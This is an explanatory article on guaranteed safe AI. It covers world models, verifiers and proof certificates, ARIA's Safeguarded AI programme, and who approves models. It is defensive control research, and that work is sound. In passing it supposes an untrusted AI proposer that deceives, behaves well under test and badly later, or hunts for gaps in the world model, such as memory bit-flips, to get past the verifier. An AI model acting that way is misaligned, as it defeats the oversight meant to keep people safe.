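# Building and validating the formal world models behind provably safe AI

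## What a world model is and why a safety proof depends on it

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for getting useful work out of an AI system that nobody has good reason to trust. The system can suggest any action, but the action goes ahead only after a separate program accepts a proof that it is safe. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio et al., 2024) gave the family its name and a common description. Several of its seventeen authors had arrived at similar plans more or less separately.

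The ambition to prove AI systems safe comes from older branches of engineering. Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, said in the *Guaranteed Safe AI* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that in the 1870s about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years, whereas an engineer today can calculate the chance that a particular bridge will fail under a particular load. The calculation uses a mathematical model of the bridge, so it is useful only if the model resembles the real bridge. Proofs about AI systems have the same limitation because they rely on a world model in place of the system's real surroundings. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect the part of the world that matters for safety.

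### How the pieces fit together

The proposer is the powerful, untrusted AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how it is built, and it could be a present-day language model. They surround it with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable, often as a limit on the probability of harm. The verifier establishes whether a proposed action, or a controller that will choose many actions, meets the specification in the world model.

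Take a self-driving car, an example that Ammann, her co-author Ben Goldhaber and their host worked through in the podcast. The proposer is a neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking commands, and nobody can say quite how. The world model is a piece of Newtonian physics, with objects, their positions and their momentum. The specification rules out collisions and violent changes of speed. Before the car turns the wheel, the verifier works out where the manoeuvre could lead over the next few moments, and if the result might breach the specification the car slows down or pulls over instead. (Running one simulation forward would not amount to a proof. A proof has to cover every way the model allows those moments to go.)

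The world model that a safety proof depends on is a separate object outside the proposer, and people should ideally be able to read it. Researchers often use the same term for something else, the internal picture of the world that a neural network may have formed.

The proposer may even write the proof itself, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as multiplying numbers is easier than factoring a large number. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, therefore asks for proof certificates, which are records of the safety argument that can be checked by a program simple enough for people to verify by hand. A deceptive proposer gains nothing by submitting a false proof, because the checker rejects it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, rest their whole case on the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. A system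 can, however, prove a true theorem about a model that is wrong.

### Origins

David Dalrymple, writing online as davidad, first set out the design in a December 2022 draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The phrase "open agency" came from Eric Drexler, whose *The Open Agency Model* opposes merging planning, decision-making, execution and auditing into a single opaque process. Kolly and Segerie (2023) explained the draft to a wider public in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. In their account, AI systems close to human level would help write a model drawing on all of human knowledge, something like a cross between Google Earth and two video games. Dalrymple thought the work would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The plan depended on what they call the "Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis", the assumption that people can make a simulation precise enough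 that a system that behaves well inside it will also behave well outside it.

Tegmark and Omohundro came to the idea from computer security. In the 1990s, George Necula had proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it behaves properly. Tegmark and Omohundro extended this to physical machines, so that a DNA synthesiser, a drone or an AI chip would not operate without a proof that the requested action met its rules. They also wrote that the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", which assumes that most of the difficulty can be overcome. According to Goldhaber, several of the researchers realised how far their plans had converged when they met at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The joint paper followed in May 2024. Its initial aims are more modest than those of the 2022 draft, since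 Ammann and Goldhaber would start with narrow fields such as power infrastructure and leave general-purpose chatbots for later, if ever.

### Why a rule about inputs and outputs is not enough

Some useful rules for a program concern only its inputs and outputs. For example, a rule can require that a tiny change to an image never changes the label a classifier gives it. Dalrymple accepts that such rules can express this kind of robustness, but says they cannot express any physical kind of safety.

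An AI system might control the one large battery on a small island grid that also has a few diesel generators, some solar panels and no cable to the mainland. (Dalrymple lists grids with energy storage among the uses.) The system outputs one of three commands: charge, hold or discharge. The harm the islanders care about is a blackout. A rule about commands alone doesn't refer to blackouts, because a blackout happens in the cables and generators after the program has issued the command. Charging the battery is harmless at noon in sunshine, but at seven on a winter evening, with one generator out of service, the same command could cause a blackout.

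Listing the permitted commands for every possible set of meter readings still requires a world model. The list is a rule about inputs and outputs, so a program could enforce it. But to decide which commands belong on it, whoever writes the list has to work out what each command would do to the grid. That person is relying on a model in their head, which nobody else can examine.

Testing, which developers mostly rely on today, is another way to avoid writing a model down. Dalrymple argues that tests cover only a finite set of cases, so finding no faults gives little confidence about the cases that nobody tried. Ammann adds that more tests might not close the gap, because a capable system might behave well under test and badly later, and a powerful one might push the world into conditions that no tester had seen. A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, but it needs a model to define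 those cases first.

### States, dynamics, actions and observations

A mathematical model, in Dalrymple's definition, has a state space and a dynamics. The state space is the list of conditions the modelled part of the world can be in. For the island, a very coarse list is enough for now: Normal, Stressed (demand is close to outrunning supply) and Blackout. The dynamics is the rule for how one state leads to the next. Actions and observations connect the model to the AI system. The actions are the system's three commands, and the observations are the meter readings. Suppose the meters always show the true state. A first draft of the dynamics might then look like this, with each cell listing the states that could come next.

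| State now | Charge | Hold | Discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal or Stressed | Normal or Stressed | Normal or Stressed |
| Stressed | Stressed or Blackout | Normal, Stressed or Blackout | Normal or Stressed |
| Blackout | Blackout | Blackout | Blackout |

Most cells in the table hold more than one state. The model is nondeterministic, meaning it allows several behaviours without giving them probabilities, and a proof has to cover them all.

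The table shows what could happen if the system carried out a given output. This is harder to work out than what will probably happen next. If the island's operators have always discharged the battery on winter evenings, a program that learned from their records might forecast those evenings very well and still contain no information about what charging would do. The verifier must have the possible outcomes of every action the proposer might suggest, including actions no sensible operator would take.

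Now let the proposer offer a controller that charges when the grid is Normal and discharges when it is Stressed. The specification requires that a grid which starts out Normal never reaches Blackout. A certificate for this can be very short. It consists of a set of states, I = {Normal, Stressed}, and the checker has to confirm three facts about it. The starting state lies in I, Blackout does not, and from any state in I the controller's action leads only to states in I. If F(s, a) stands for the cell in row s and column a, and π(s) for the action the controller picks in state s, the last condition reads

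F(s, π(s)) ⊆ I for every s in I.

The proof depends on two cells, Normal with Charge and Stressed with Discharge. Both contain only Normal and Stressed, so the grid never leaves I, and the controller is provably safe in this model.

### A correct proof about a wrong model

One cloudy evening a generator fails. The controller discharges the battery, which keeps the lights on for three hours. Then the battery is empty, "discharge" no longer does anything, and the island goes dark. The proof had no mistake, but one cell of the table was wrong because whoever wrote it forgot that batteries run down.

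Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against a model, from validation, which checks the model against the world. Here verification succeeded, but no one validated the model. A small program can do the verification with near certainty, but validation requires measurements and expert judgement, and it is never complete in the way a proof is.

Adding Blackout to the faulty cell would correct the table, but the old certificate would then fail. No other certificate could replace it, because under any controller the grid might become Stressed and then move to Blackout. The islanders would have to add detail to the model, starting with the battery's charge, or give up proving that a blackout never happens and instead prove a limit on its probability.

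The same gap shows up in working software. *MAGS* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that translate a task into a formal description and then prove their output safe in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The finished product then went through a separate safety check. For programs that run on graphics chips and for robot control, every output with a proof also passed this check, because the formal description already contained the properties the check measured. For terminal commands, the proof and the check sometimes disagreed, and *MAGS* traces the disagreement to the quality of the formal description. These settings are small compared with a power grid, so the robotics result is only somewhat encouraging.

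*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works on the models that AI systems learn for planning and control, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is safe. The island's table would have made accurate predictions for months, because it goes wrong only once the battery is empty. Errors can also enter through the sensors, the record of past states, or the way a planner uses the predictions.

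The architecture does offer a place to look for such errors. Ammann concedes that the guarantee holds only relative to the model, but points out that the assumptions are at least explicit, so an outsider can say which part is wrong. Anyone who knew about batteries could have found the faulty entry by reading the table.

People disagree about how good the model has to be. In the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic thought that building a readable model that predicts the world as well as the proposer does was very likely unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. The critic argued that before the proposer could run any code, the model would have to distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw, and that a cautious verifier would block all code if its model could not do this. A defender replied that the model need only predict the variables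 in the specification, over the range of outputs the AI might produce. Engineers, for example, prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. The critic still disagreed, on the grounds that a safety variable can depend on almost anything.

The defender's reply is persuasive where people already know which quantities matter, as grid engineers mostly do. For an assistant that talks to millions of people about any topic, the critic seems right, and Ammann herself says the framework does not suit a natural-language chatbot.

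### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a world model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would bring if it worked.

- Level 0 has no explicit model, and so no author. Any assumptions about the world lie hidden in the system's training data and code. A network that learned to run the island's battery by trial and error would be at this level.
- Level 1 is a black-box simulator that a learning algorithm produces from data. An example is a neural network that has trained on ten years of grid records and predicts the next hour, but whose workings nobody can read.
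- At level 2 a learning algorithm writes many candidate models of what causes what, with probabilities attached. People test the algorithm by checking that it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already published. Given the island's records, it should take the textbook account of how generators respond to a sudden load seriously.
- Level 3 consists of one or more such causal models that human experts have audited in full. Machine learning may help with the drafting. The island's table would belong here once grid engineers had been through every cell and put numbers to it.
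- Level 4 demands a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws, meaning that it may leave out detail but never a behaviour that physics permits. Engineers or AI systems could write the model, and a proof checker would compare it with the physics. Ammann, who links this level to Tegmark and Omohundro, thinks it may be feasible for hardware such as tamper-proof components.
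- Level 5 uses no particular model, so nobody has to write one. The proof must hold in every possible world. A proof that a program always halts within a thousand steps comes close.

The paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI requires a world model that the proof can refer to, which excludes level 0, however well the system performs. Level 1 meets the wording, but it is hard to see what the guarantee would be worth. The defender in the online discussion acknowledged that one could train a black box to predict exactly the variables that define harm, then easily read off whether it predicted any harm, but added that one might not trust the answer much without a further guarantee from learning theory.

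Level 5 has the opposite problem. It covers all possible worlds, including some in which every cable on the island snaps at once, so no controller can prevent blackouts in all of them. The rules that can still be proved are mostly ones about inputs and outputs that cannot express physical harm.

The intermediate levels differ in the effort they take as well as in strength, and a single model can mix them. The electronics inside the battery might reach level 4 while the islanders' demand for electricity stays at level 2, with wider margins to compensate. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes to join learning and proof more closely. An agent would refine a predictive model as it gained experience and also build a simpler symbolic version that a verifier could use. This is still a research vision, though it draws on earlier work in which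 researchers learned models and measured how far the simplified version departed from the detailed one. Dalrymple's programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, aims at levels 2 to 4.

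## Who is to build the model: the ARIA programme's plan and its revision

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is an attempt to organise the work of writing and checking world models at levels 2 to 4, with £59 million of public money. It started in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027. ARIA has since cancelled one of the programme's three original parts and redirected another to a different problem.

### The division of labour

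In his 2024 thesis for the programme, Dalrymple split the job between five groups. Mathematicians define a language for models, specifications and proofs. Software engineers turn the language into a platform that keeps a history of every change. Fine-tuned AI systems draft the models from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and scientific papers. Domain experts, such as grid engineers, correct the drafts and audit the result. Social scientists devise ways for the people affected to deliberate on how much risk is acceptable.

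Dalrymple assigned the drafting of the model to AI systems because he doubted that people could write enough of it by hand. He quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who wrote that the complexity of the outside world is "endless" and that researchers should stop trying to build it into their systems. But people still have to audit the drafts, because every later step depends on the model being right about what could happen.

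The language and the platform would be open to everyone, so companies and countries could check each other's certificates. The drafting and proving systems would stay inside one secure British organisation, because Dalrymple thought the same abilities could help people misuse AI.

ARIA split its funding along these divisions. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised £14.2 million for three to six software teams. ARIA's call for social scientists offered £3.4 million, with another £1 million planned for a later study of the programme's effects on society. ARIA had nine teams for applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

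| Group | Job in the 2024 plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorists | Define the modelling language | 15 of 22 projects were active in August and 7 had closed |
| Software teams | Build the platform and its interfaces | Work continues, with more money and a wider scope |
| One non-profit AI organisation | Fine-tune AI systems to draft models and find proofs | ARIA cancelled the £18m award |
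| Application teams | Try the method on grids, supply chains and the like | ARIA dropped the second round and funded eight cybersecurity projects instead |
| Social scientists | Design public deliberation and governance | Six teams hold awards |

The theorists owe the programme one document, which ARIA describes as a dissertation-length definition of the languages. Everybody else's models depend on it.

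### Which parts of the world qualify

Dalrymple listed seven features of a good domain for an early demonstration. Its problems should range in size from almost trivial to beyond today's methods. It should already have a controller or forecast to compare against, and mastering it should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Lack of trust should be the obstacle to automating it. The data should be free of systematic bias, or the team should have a plan for dealing with it. Finally, the domain should be "known in principle" and "predictable in principle". Whether anyone could write the model depends on these last two conditions.

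A domain is known in principle if scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it in enough detail. The remaining difficulty should be the number of components or, less desirably, the amount of computation needed. A domain is predictable in principle if small errors in the starting conditions do not grow enough to make the forecast useless.

An electricity grid does well on both counts. The physics of cables and generators is in textbooks, and the operators have meters. The difficulty is the number of components in a national grid. A national economy fails because economists disagree about what causes recessions. The effect of a chatbot on its users' beliefs also fails, because it is hard even to measure. Weather three weeks ahead fails because it is too hard to predict, though tomorrow's weather may pass.

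Applied strictly, the conditions would exclude some of Dalrymple's own candidates. One is infectious disease, where many infections go unrecorded and the course of an epidemic depends on how people behave when frightened. Another is research planning, where the outcome depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

The conditions are also hard to reconcile with the programme's larger ambition. Dalrymple wanted models from different fields to connect, because harm passes from one field to another. In his example, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity and a vaccine project changes the epidemic. Together, the models should describe every causal pathway by which a particular AI deployment might do harm. Taken to its conclusion, this leads to one composite model of all the processes critical to humanity's safety, much as in the 2022 draft. Such a model would have to include whether people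 obey a lockdown, and nobody understands that the way engineers understand an electrical transformer. The conditions don't contradict the larger ambition, because they applied only to early demonstrations, but success on a power grid would be little evidence of whether the composite model is possible.

Even a favourable domain takes a lot of groundwork, because much of the knowledge a model needs comes from people who have never described their work in equations. According to ARIA, the start-up HASH, which leads a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people who work in them. It then built a library of models of the processes they described.

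### What ARIA changed, and why

ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single non-profit, and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In November 2025, with the deadline close, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected, and that he now thought ordinary commercial models would soon supply most of the abilities the money was meant to buy. One of the colleagues asked why they did not stop the competition at once. They did, and the money went to the tools instead.

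This was a reasonable bet for proof search. ARIA's cybersecurity call cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models had to write a provably correct program from only a formal specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The evidence was less direct for drafting world models. Dalrymple pointed to measurements by the non-profit METR of the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. But a draft model of a grid can only be checked against the grid itself, not against a specification as a program can.

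The cancellation also removed the non-profit itself. Dalrymple had wanted it to have excellent security and a diverse board whose only mission was to make sure that the benefits of its releases substantially exceeded the risks. ARIA had invited the social scientists to test that board's rules and to draft decision procedures for its bylaws. Models from companies whose boards ARIA does not choose will now do the drafting and proving. Dalrymple hopes that these companies will train their models on the open-source tools, which would make the models better at formal proof, but anyone can use the tools without taking on any duties.

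Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the second round of applications in physical domains such as energy. It said events had refuted the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The programme had planned to show that people could get the benefits of a dangerous system through a gatekeeper, its name for the model, specification and verifier together. If anyone can download a comparable system, a gatekeeper on the national grid protects the grid from its own controller but doesn't stop an attacker from using such a system elsewhere.

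That also weakened the strategic case for the programme. Dalrymple had modelled AI development as a game in which two players each choose a safe route or the mainstream one. The safe route makes an accident less likely, but it takes longer and yields less in the meantime. If it takes several decades and yields almost nothing until then, neither player wants it. If it takes less than about fifteen years and yields more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI, each player does best to choose it provided the other does too. Dalrymple hoped that a working demonstration would persuade governments and companies that they were in the second situation. But a single year of progress had been enough to overturn the programme's own plans, which made fifteen years a long time to ask a competitor to wait.

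Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, published a second thesis in May 2026. She judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and made society's resilience the immediate goal, starting with cybersecurity.

Cybersecurity suits formal proof unusually well. The call covers only "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. According to the call, the ways into such a system are limited, and people can in principle describe all of them. People designed the processor and wrote the code, so the thing to be modelled already has a design. Even so, a formal model is often missing. Manufacturers typically describe what a processor's instructions do in hundreds of pages of prose, and two processors built from the same prose can behave differently.

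The boundary also excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampered supplies and physical eavesdropping on the hardware. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the losses. ARIA also concedes in the call that a specification may be incomplete and that the list of threats may omit real ones. An independent team therefore tries to break each component. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to write and verify a component, and the independent team, which can watch the whole process, then has a week to attack it. The last week is for reviewing the attack and choosing the next target.

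ARIA has since backed eight projects with £22 million, up from the £20 million it first announced. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA now takes proposals on a rolling basis. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, which leaves time for one full cycle and most of a second by early December, so it is too soon to judge them.

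### From correctness to consistency

The second thesis still includes domains that fail Dalrymple's conditions. Ammann mentions climate, epidemics, ecology and the macroeconomy, where the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. She writes that formal methods could make models in these fields easier to audit and combine, but that this may mean "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency", which is a substantial change.

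Ammann does not define the two words, but their ordinary meanings in logic are clear enough. Let R be everything the real system can do, M everything the model allows, and S everything the specification accepts. The verifier proves that M ⊆ S. People are protected only if the model is also correct in the sense that it leaves out nothing the real system can do:

R ⊆ M and M ⊆ S, therefore R ⊆ S.

A model is consistent if its parts do not contradict each other, so that M contains at least one possible behaviour. A stricter definition also requires one of those behaviours to match the measurements so far. Neither definition implies R ⊆ M, which the conclusion about the real system depends on. The island's faulty table would have met both definitions for months.

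Consistency is still worth checking. If the parts of a model contradict each other, M is empty, so M ⊆ S holds for any specification and the model can be used to certify anything as safe. A consistency check might also reveal that an epidemic model and a hospital model assume different numbers of beds, which a minister relying on both would want to know.

Ammann acknowledges that the goal in scientific modelling is not certified autonomy. Nobody could establish R ⊆ M for ecology or the macroeconomy, so requiring correctness would exclude these fields. But dropping that requirement gives up the safety guarantee. A model that has passed only a consistency check can inform a decision, but it should not be the basis for letting an untrusted proposer act. The danger is that people will use "verified" both for these models and for models shown to be correct.

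### Who may approve a model

Approving a world model for use involves judgements of fact and judgements about acceptable risk. How long the island's battery lasts is a matter of fact that a vote could not settle. Whether one blackout in ten years is acceptable depends on what the islanders will tolerate, and engineers have no special authority on that. Under Dalrymple's plan, experts therefore audit the model, while stakeholders deliberate on acceptable risk and on whether a deployment should go ahead. The plan does not settle who appoints the experts or whose refusal would stop a deployment.

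The developer usually knows the system best, but it loses money when an audit takes a long time, which is a good reason not to let it approve its own model. A regulator can have the legal power to refuse approval, but it depends on the developer for evidence. Ammann adds that a regulator who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe the proof is about the system in question. One of the six teams that ARIA funds, from the University of Birmingham and the CISPA research centre in Germany, is working on privacy-preserving verification, which could let an outsider check a certificate without seeing the developer's secrets.

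Independent experts have less at stake financially, but the choice of experts matters. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on past disasters to argue that the harms of high-consequence systems arise from technology and institutions together, so technical expertise alone is not enough to address them. It also warns that the search for risks can become an empty ritual, in which an organisation feels it has a risk under control but has learned nothing about it. An audit of a world model could easily become such a ritual if the auditors only had to sign a form.

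The public can contribute facts as well as preferences. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) starts from STPA, a safety engineering method in which analysts identify possible losses and then model the controls meant to prevent them. Analysts normally consult designers, managers and operators. The paper proposes adding people who have no direct part in the system but are committed to the public interest and have a different kind of knowledge. Its running example is a city that uses an algorithm in decisions about benefits and may wrongly refuse someone. A person who has helped others appeal against such refusals might well know of a failure that is missing from the designers' diagram. So it is useful to leave facts to experts and values to everybody else, but that division should not exclude the public from work on the model.

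*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine people's views to decide which options society should permit, for example which actions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval. Markus Brill, a co-author, leads ARIA's team on social choice, the mathematical study of collective decisions. In the paper's setting, each voter rates every option and says which ones are acceptable. The simplest rule permits any option that a fixed share of voters accepts. This rule can treat a minority badly because it does not distinguish mild, scattered objections from those of a single group that would suffer severely.

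Their main remedy gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group G out of n voters can block an option c if everyone in G finds c unacceptable and

(share of all options that everyone in G prefers to c) > 1 − |G|/n.

Suppose the island has 100 households and ten possible rules for rationing power in a shortage. Under one of them, the 25 households at the far end of the line always lose power first. The other 75 households accept this rule, so it would pass a 75% threshold. But the 25 are a quarter of the voters, and they can block the rule if they all find it unacceptable and agree that more than three quarters of the options, here at least eight, are better. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1981 that a group cannot have a guaranteed veto larger than its share of the voters unless society accepts that sometimes no option will survive.

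Dong and colleagues favour a variant in which the strength of the veto also depends on how many voters accept the option under challenge. In five datasets, drawn from elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral choices, the rules that could violate one of their principles in theory also did so in practice. This is the most precise answer so far to how a divided public could approve anything, but it still takes the lists of options and voters as given. The households must also know how each rule would affect them, and they would learn that from the world model. If the model underestimates the blackouts at the far end of the line, the households there will have consented to something other than what they get.

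For harms that include deaths, the public's answer must also be in a form that a verifier can use. ARIA suggests societal risk curves, which the nuclear and aviation industries already use. Such a curve shows how often society will tolerate accidents that kill a given number of people, so a specification could take its probability limits directly from the curve.

Other work from the sociotechnical teams is more about institutions. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Tan and colleagues call for aligning AI systems and institutions together, using "thick models of value". Aviv Ovadya leads the team on deliberative specifications. Before the ARIA award, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues had argued in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) that democratic governance is most valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole, and had pointed to early experiments by Meta and Anthropic. *Deliberation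 in legal texts* (2026), by Smith, Redman and Thorburn, collects examples from different countries of laws that establish public deliberation, including the clauses that make it binding. Those clauses are important here because, without them, a developer can deploy a system against a citizens' panel's advice.

The most defensible arrangement is probably to divide the approval. Independent experts would be responsible for the dynamics, the affected public would set the limits on risk, and a regulator would make the final decision and keep the power to withdraw it. None of ARIA's documents proposes all of this. Approval also has to be renewed whenever someone changes the model, and a grid changes with every new solar panel. ARIA's funding ends in 2027, and Ammann lists the maintenance and governance of the open-source tools after that date among her open questions.

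## Choosing what the model covers and how coarse it may be

A safety proof does not cover anything that the world model leaves out. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore made coverage part of their definition of the model. It should include every potential future effect of the AI system and its environment that is relevant to the safety specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of caution about those effects. This is less than a complete model of the world, so the people who write it have to decide which parts of the world to include and how much detail to keep about each.

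### Where to draw the boundary

The specification largely determines what the model must include. If the islanders forbid only blackouts, the model needs the battery's charge, the generators' faults, the sunshine and the demand for electricity. If they also forbid injuries, it needs the battery's temperature too, because a battery can catch fire without causing a blackout. Less obviously, the price of diesel also matters, because the islanders let the tanks run low when fuel is expensive.

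The word "future" means the model must also cover battery wear, because a controller that is safe this month might wear the battery out through hard use and cause a blackout in five years. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a controller for a limited period and checking it again before renewal. A model of the next 24 hours can then treat the battery's wear as fixed. But these checks can miss slow damage, because each day's proof succeeds until the battery is too worn for any controller to pass.

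Leaving something out of the model assumes that it cannot affect the harm in question, and no proof inside the model can support that assumption. For example, the usual digital model of computer memory treats each cell as separate from its neighbours, but in densely packed chips a program that repeatedly reads one row can flip bits in the next. Attackers have used physical weaknesses of this kind to break into formally verified systems. The right pattern of reads would rarely occur by accident, but a capable proposer looking for gaps in the model might well find it.

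A model can allow for what lies outside its boundary without describing it. The island's model can leave out clouds if it lets the solar panels produce anything from nothing to their full capacity at any moment. A proof then has to cover every kind of weather, including weather the island never gets.

### Merging states soundly

A model can describe what it covers in fine or coarse detail. A coarser set of states can make a specification easier to write and a proof easier to find, but it makes the predictions less accurate. For a safety proof to apply to the real system, the simplified model must be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more, such as a blackout that could never happen.

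A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the exact condition, under the name "sound abstraction". There is a detailed set of states X with a dynamics f, and a coarse set of states A with a dynamics g. A relation a connects the two by giving each detailed state one or more coarse labels. The coarse model is sound if

f ; a ⪯ a ; g

where the semicolon means "then". On the left, the detailed system takes a step and somebody labels the result. On the right, somebody labels the starting state and the coarse model takes the step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right-hand side must allow for everything on the left. In the footnote f and g return probability distributions, but for a model without probabilities, such as the island's table, the condition is ordinary containment of sets. With u for the system's command, it reads

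a(f(x, u)) ⊆ g(a(x), u) for every detailed state x and every command u.

For a proof in the coarse model to protect anyone, every detailed state must also have at least one label, and every state in which the lights are out must have the label Blackout. If a burning battery had no label, a step into that state would add nothing to the left-hand side, and the table could still pass the test.

Suppose the detailed model of the island records the battery's charge and the voltage at the far end of the line, in whole volts. At 220 volts or more the grid is Normal. From 200 to 219 it is Stressed, so that label covers twenty different voltages. Below 200 the protective switches disconnect everyone, which is a Blackout. Suppose also that when the system holds the battery, the voltage can move by up to 8 volts either way in ten minutes.

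| Voltage now | Possible voltages after Hold | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 219 | 211 to 227 | Stressed, Normal |
| 210 | 202 to 218 | Stressed |
| 203 | 195 to 211 | Blackout, Stressed |

The coarse cell for Stressed and Hold must contain every label that any of the twenty voltages can lead to. It therefore contains all three labels, as it did in the island's first table, although no single voltage can lead to all three. Merging the voltages also allows a faster blackout. In the detailed model, the grid needs at least three steps of holding to fall from 220 volts to a blackout (212, 204, 196), but in the coarse model it can do so in two, from Normal to Stressed and then to Blackout.

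The shortcut rules out some good controllers. Suppose that discharging a charged battery raises the voltage by 2 to 10 volts per step. As long as the battery lasts, a controller that holds at 210 volts or more and discharges below that will never cause a blackout. Nobody can prove this in the coarse model, which does not distinguish 210 volts from 203. Splitting Stressed into an upper and a lower half would fix the problem, but every split multiplies the number of states. A grid with thirty substations and only three voltage bands at each has 3³⁰ combinations, or about 200 trillion. Verifiers have ways to avoid checking them one by one, but modellers merge states because the numbers get this large.

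The containment test would also have caught the island's original mistake. At 203 volts with an empty battery, discharging has the same effect as holding, so the voltage can fall to 195. The label Blackout then appears on the left-hand side, but the table's cell for Stressed and Discharge contained only Normal and Stressed. The test works here only because the detailed model includes the battery's charge. The test compares one mathematical description with another and cannot compare either with the island, so people need some other reason to trust the most detailed description.

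### Starting from physics

Physics itself could serve as that description, which is the idea behind level 4 in the paper's ranking of world models. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics is unfinished, but argue that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, one of the unfinished parts, seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. They would add a clause to the specification to keep the system inside the domains where the theories hold. Omohundro puts the limit at about 10¹¹ electronvolts, the energy up to which experiments have confirmed the theories. A chemical bond involves fewer than ten. Tegmark, in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, describes the goal as making harm impossible according to the laws of physics.

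It is hard to get from particle physics to a model of a diesel generator. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense, and suggest building up in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. The guarantee would hold only if each layer were a sound abstraction of the one below. In an online debate, one critic of the approach pointed out that the approximations physicists use are local and depend on observations. Nobody has worked out from particle physics alone how water freezes under pressure, without measurements of water to show which approximations to make. A physicist defending the approach replied that each simplification loses accuracy in a way that people understand and can check.

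Both are probably right, but the condition f ; a ⪯ a ; g requires a proven limit on the loss of accuracy at every layer, not just an understanding of that loss. Engineers have rarely needed such a limit because they can measure the finished product. The laws of physics also don't provide the starting state, such as how much charge the battery has tonight. Level 4 therefore looks plausible for the tamper-proof components Ammann has in mind, but remote for a whole island.

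### How added caution ends in a vacuous bound

A modeller who is unsure about a number can always widen its range and keep the model sound, but too wide a range makes the proof useless. Suppose the engineers don't quite trust the figure of 2 to 10 volts for discharging, and widen it by m volts at each end, to between 2 − m and 10 + m. With m = 2, the voltage still cannot fall during discharge, so the proof works. With m = 3, it might fall by one volt, from 200 to 199, and cause a blackout. Holding and charging are worse, so the verifier now rejects every controller. The only bound it can still prove is that the probability of a blackout is at most 1. Such a bound is called vacuous, because it is true but too loose to permit any useful action.

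Time can have the same effect. Suppose a controller provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. According to another footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, people should then believe that the controller will meet the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ten-minute steps and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each, the chance of no error is 87% over a day, 36% over a week and a little over 1% over thirty days. Shorter approval periods improve these odds, but only because the guarantee covers less time.

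Sometimes the looseness comes from the method of proof, even when people know the system well. Omohundro gave a small example in the discussion below Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a list of projects for the field. Suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1. The simplest way to calculate with ranges treats the two x's in x − x as unrelated, so the result lies somewhere between −1 and 1, although the true answer is always 0. Splitting the range into ten equal pieces and handling each one separately narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. More computation can therefore reduce this kind of looseness, but the engineers still need measurements to learn how their battery behaves.

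This fix can take a lot of computation. A critic in the same discussion said that ranges grow enormously as they pass through a real language model, and that tracking every correlation takes exponentially long. Omohundro replied that nobody needs to put bounds on the neural network, because it can write a simple program or controller and the proof can be about that. The critic answered that requiring this for every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly leave users unable to compete with those who just run the network. A simple controller may be good enough for the island's battery, but the critic has a point about tasks that only a large neural network does well.

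### Leaving human behaviour open

People are part of most systems worth protecting, and they are hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to an AI of human-level generality. They instead propose a nondeterministic model, which only lists the things each person might do, and a proof has to cover every combination of those actions.

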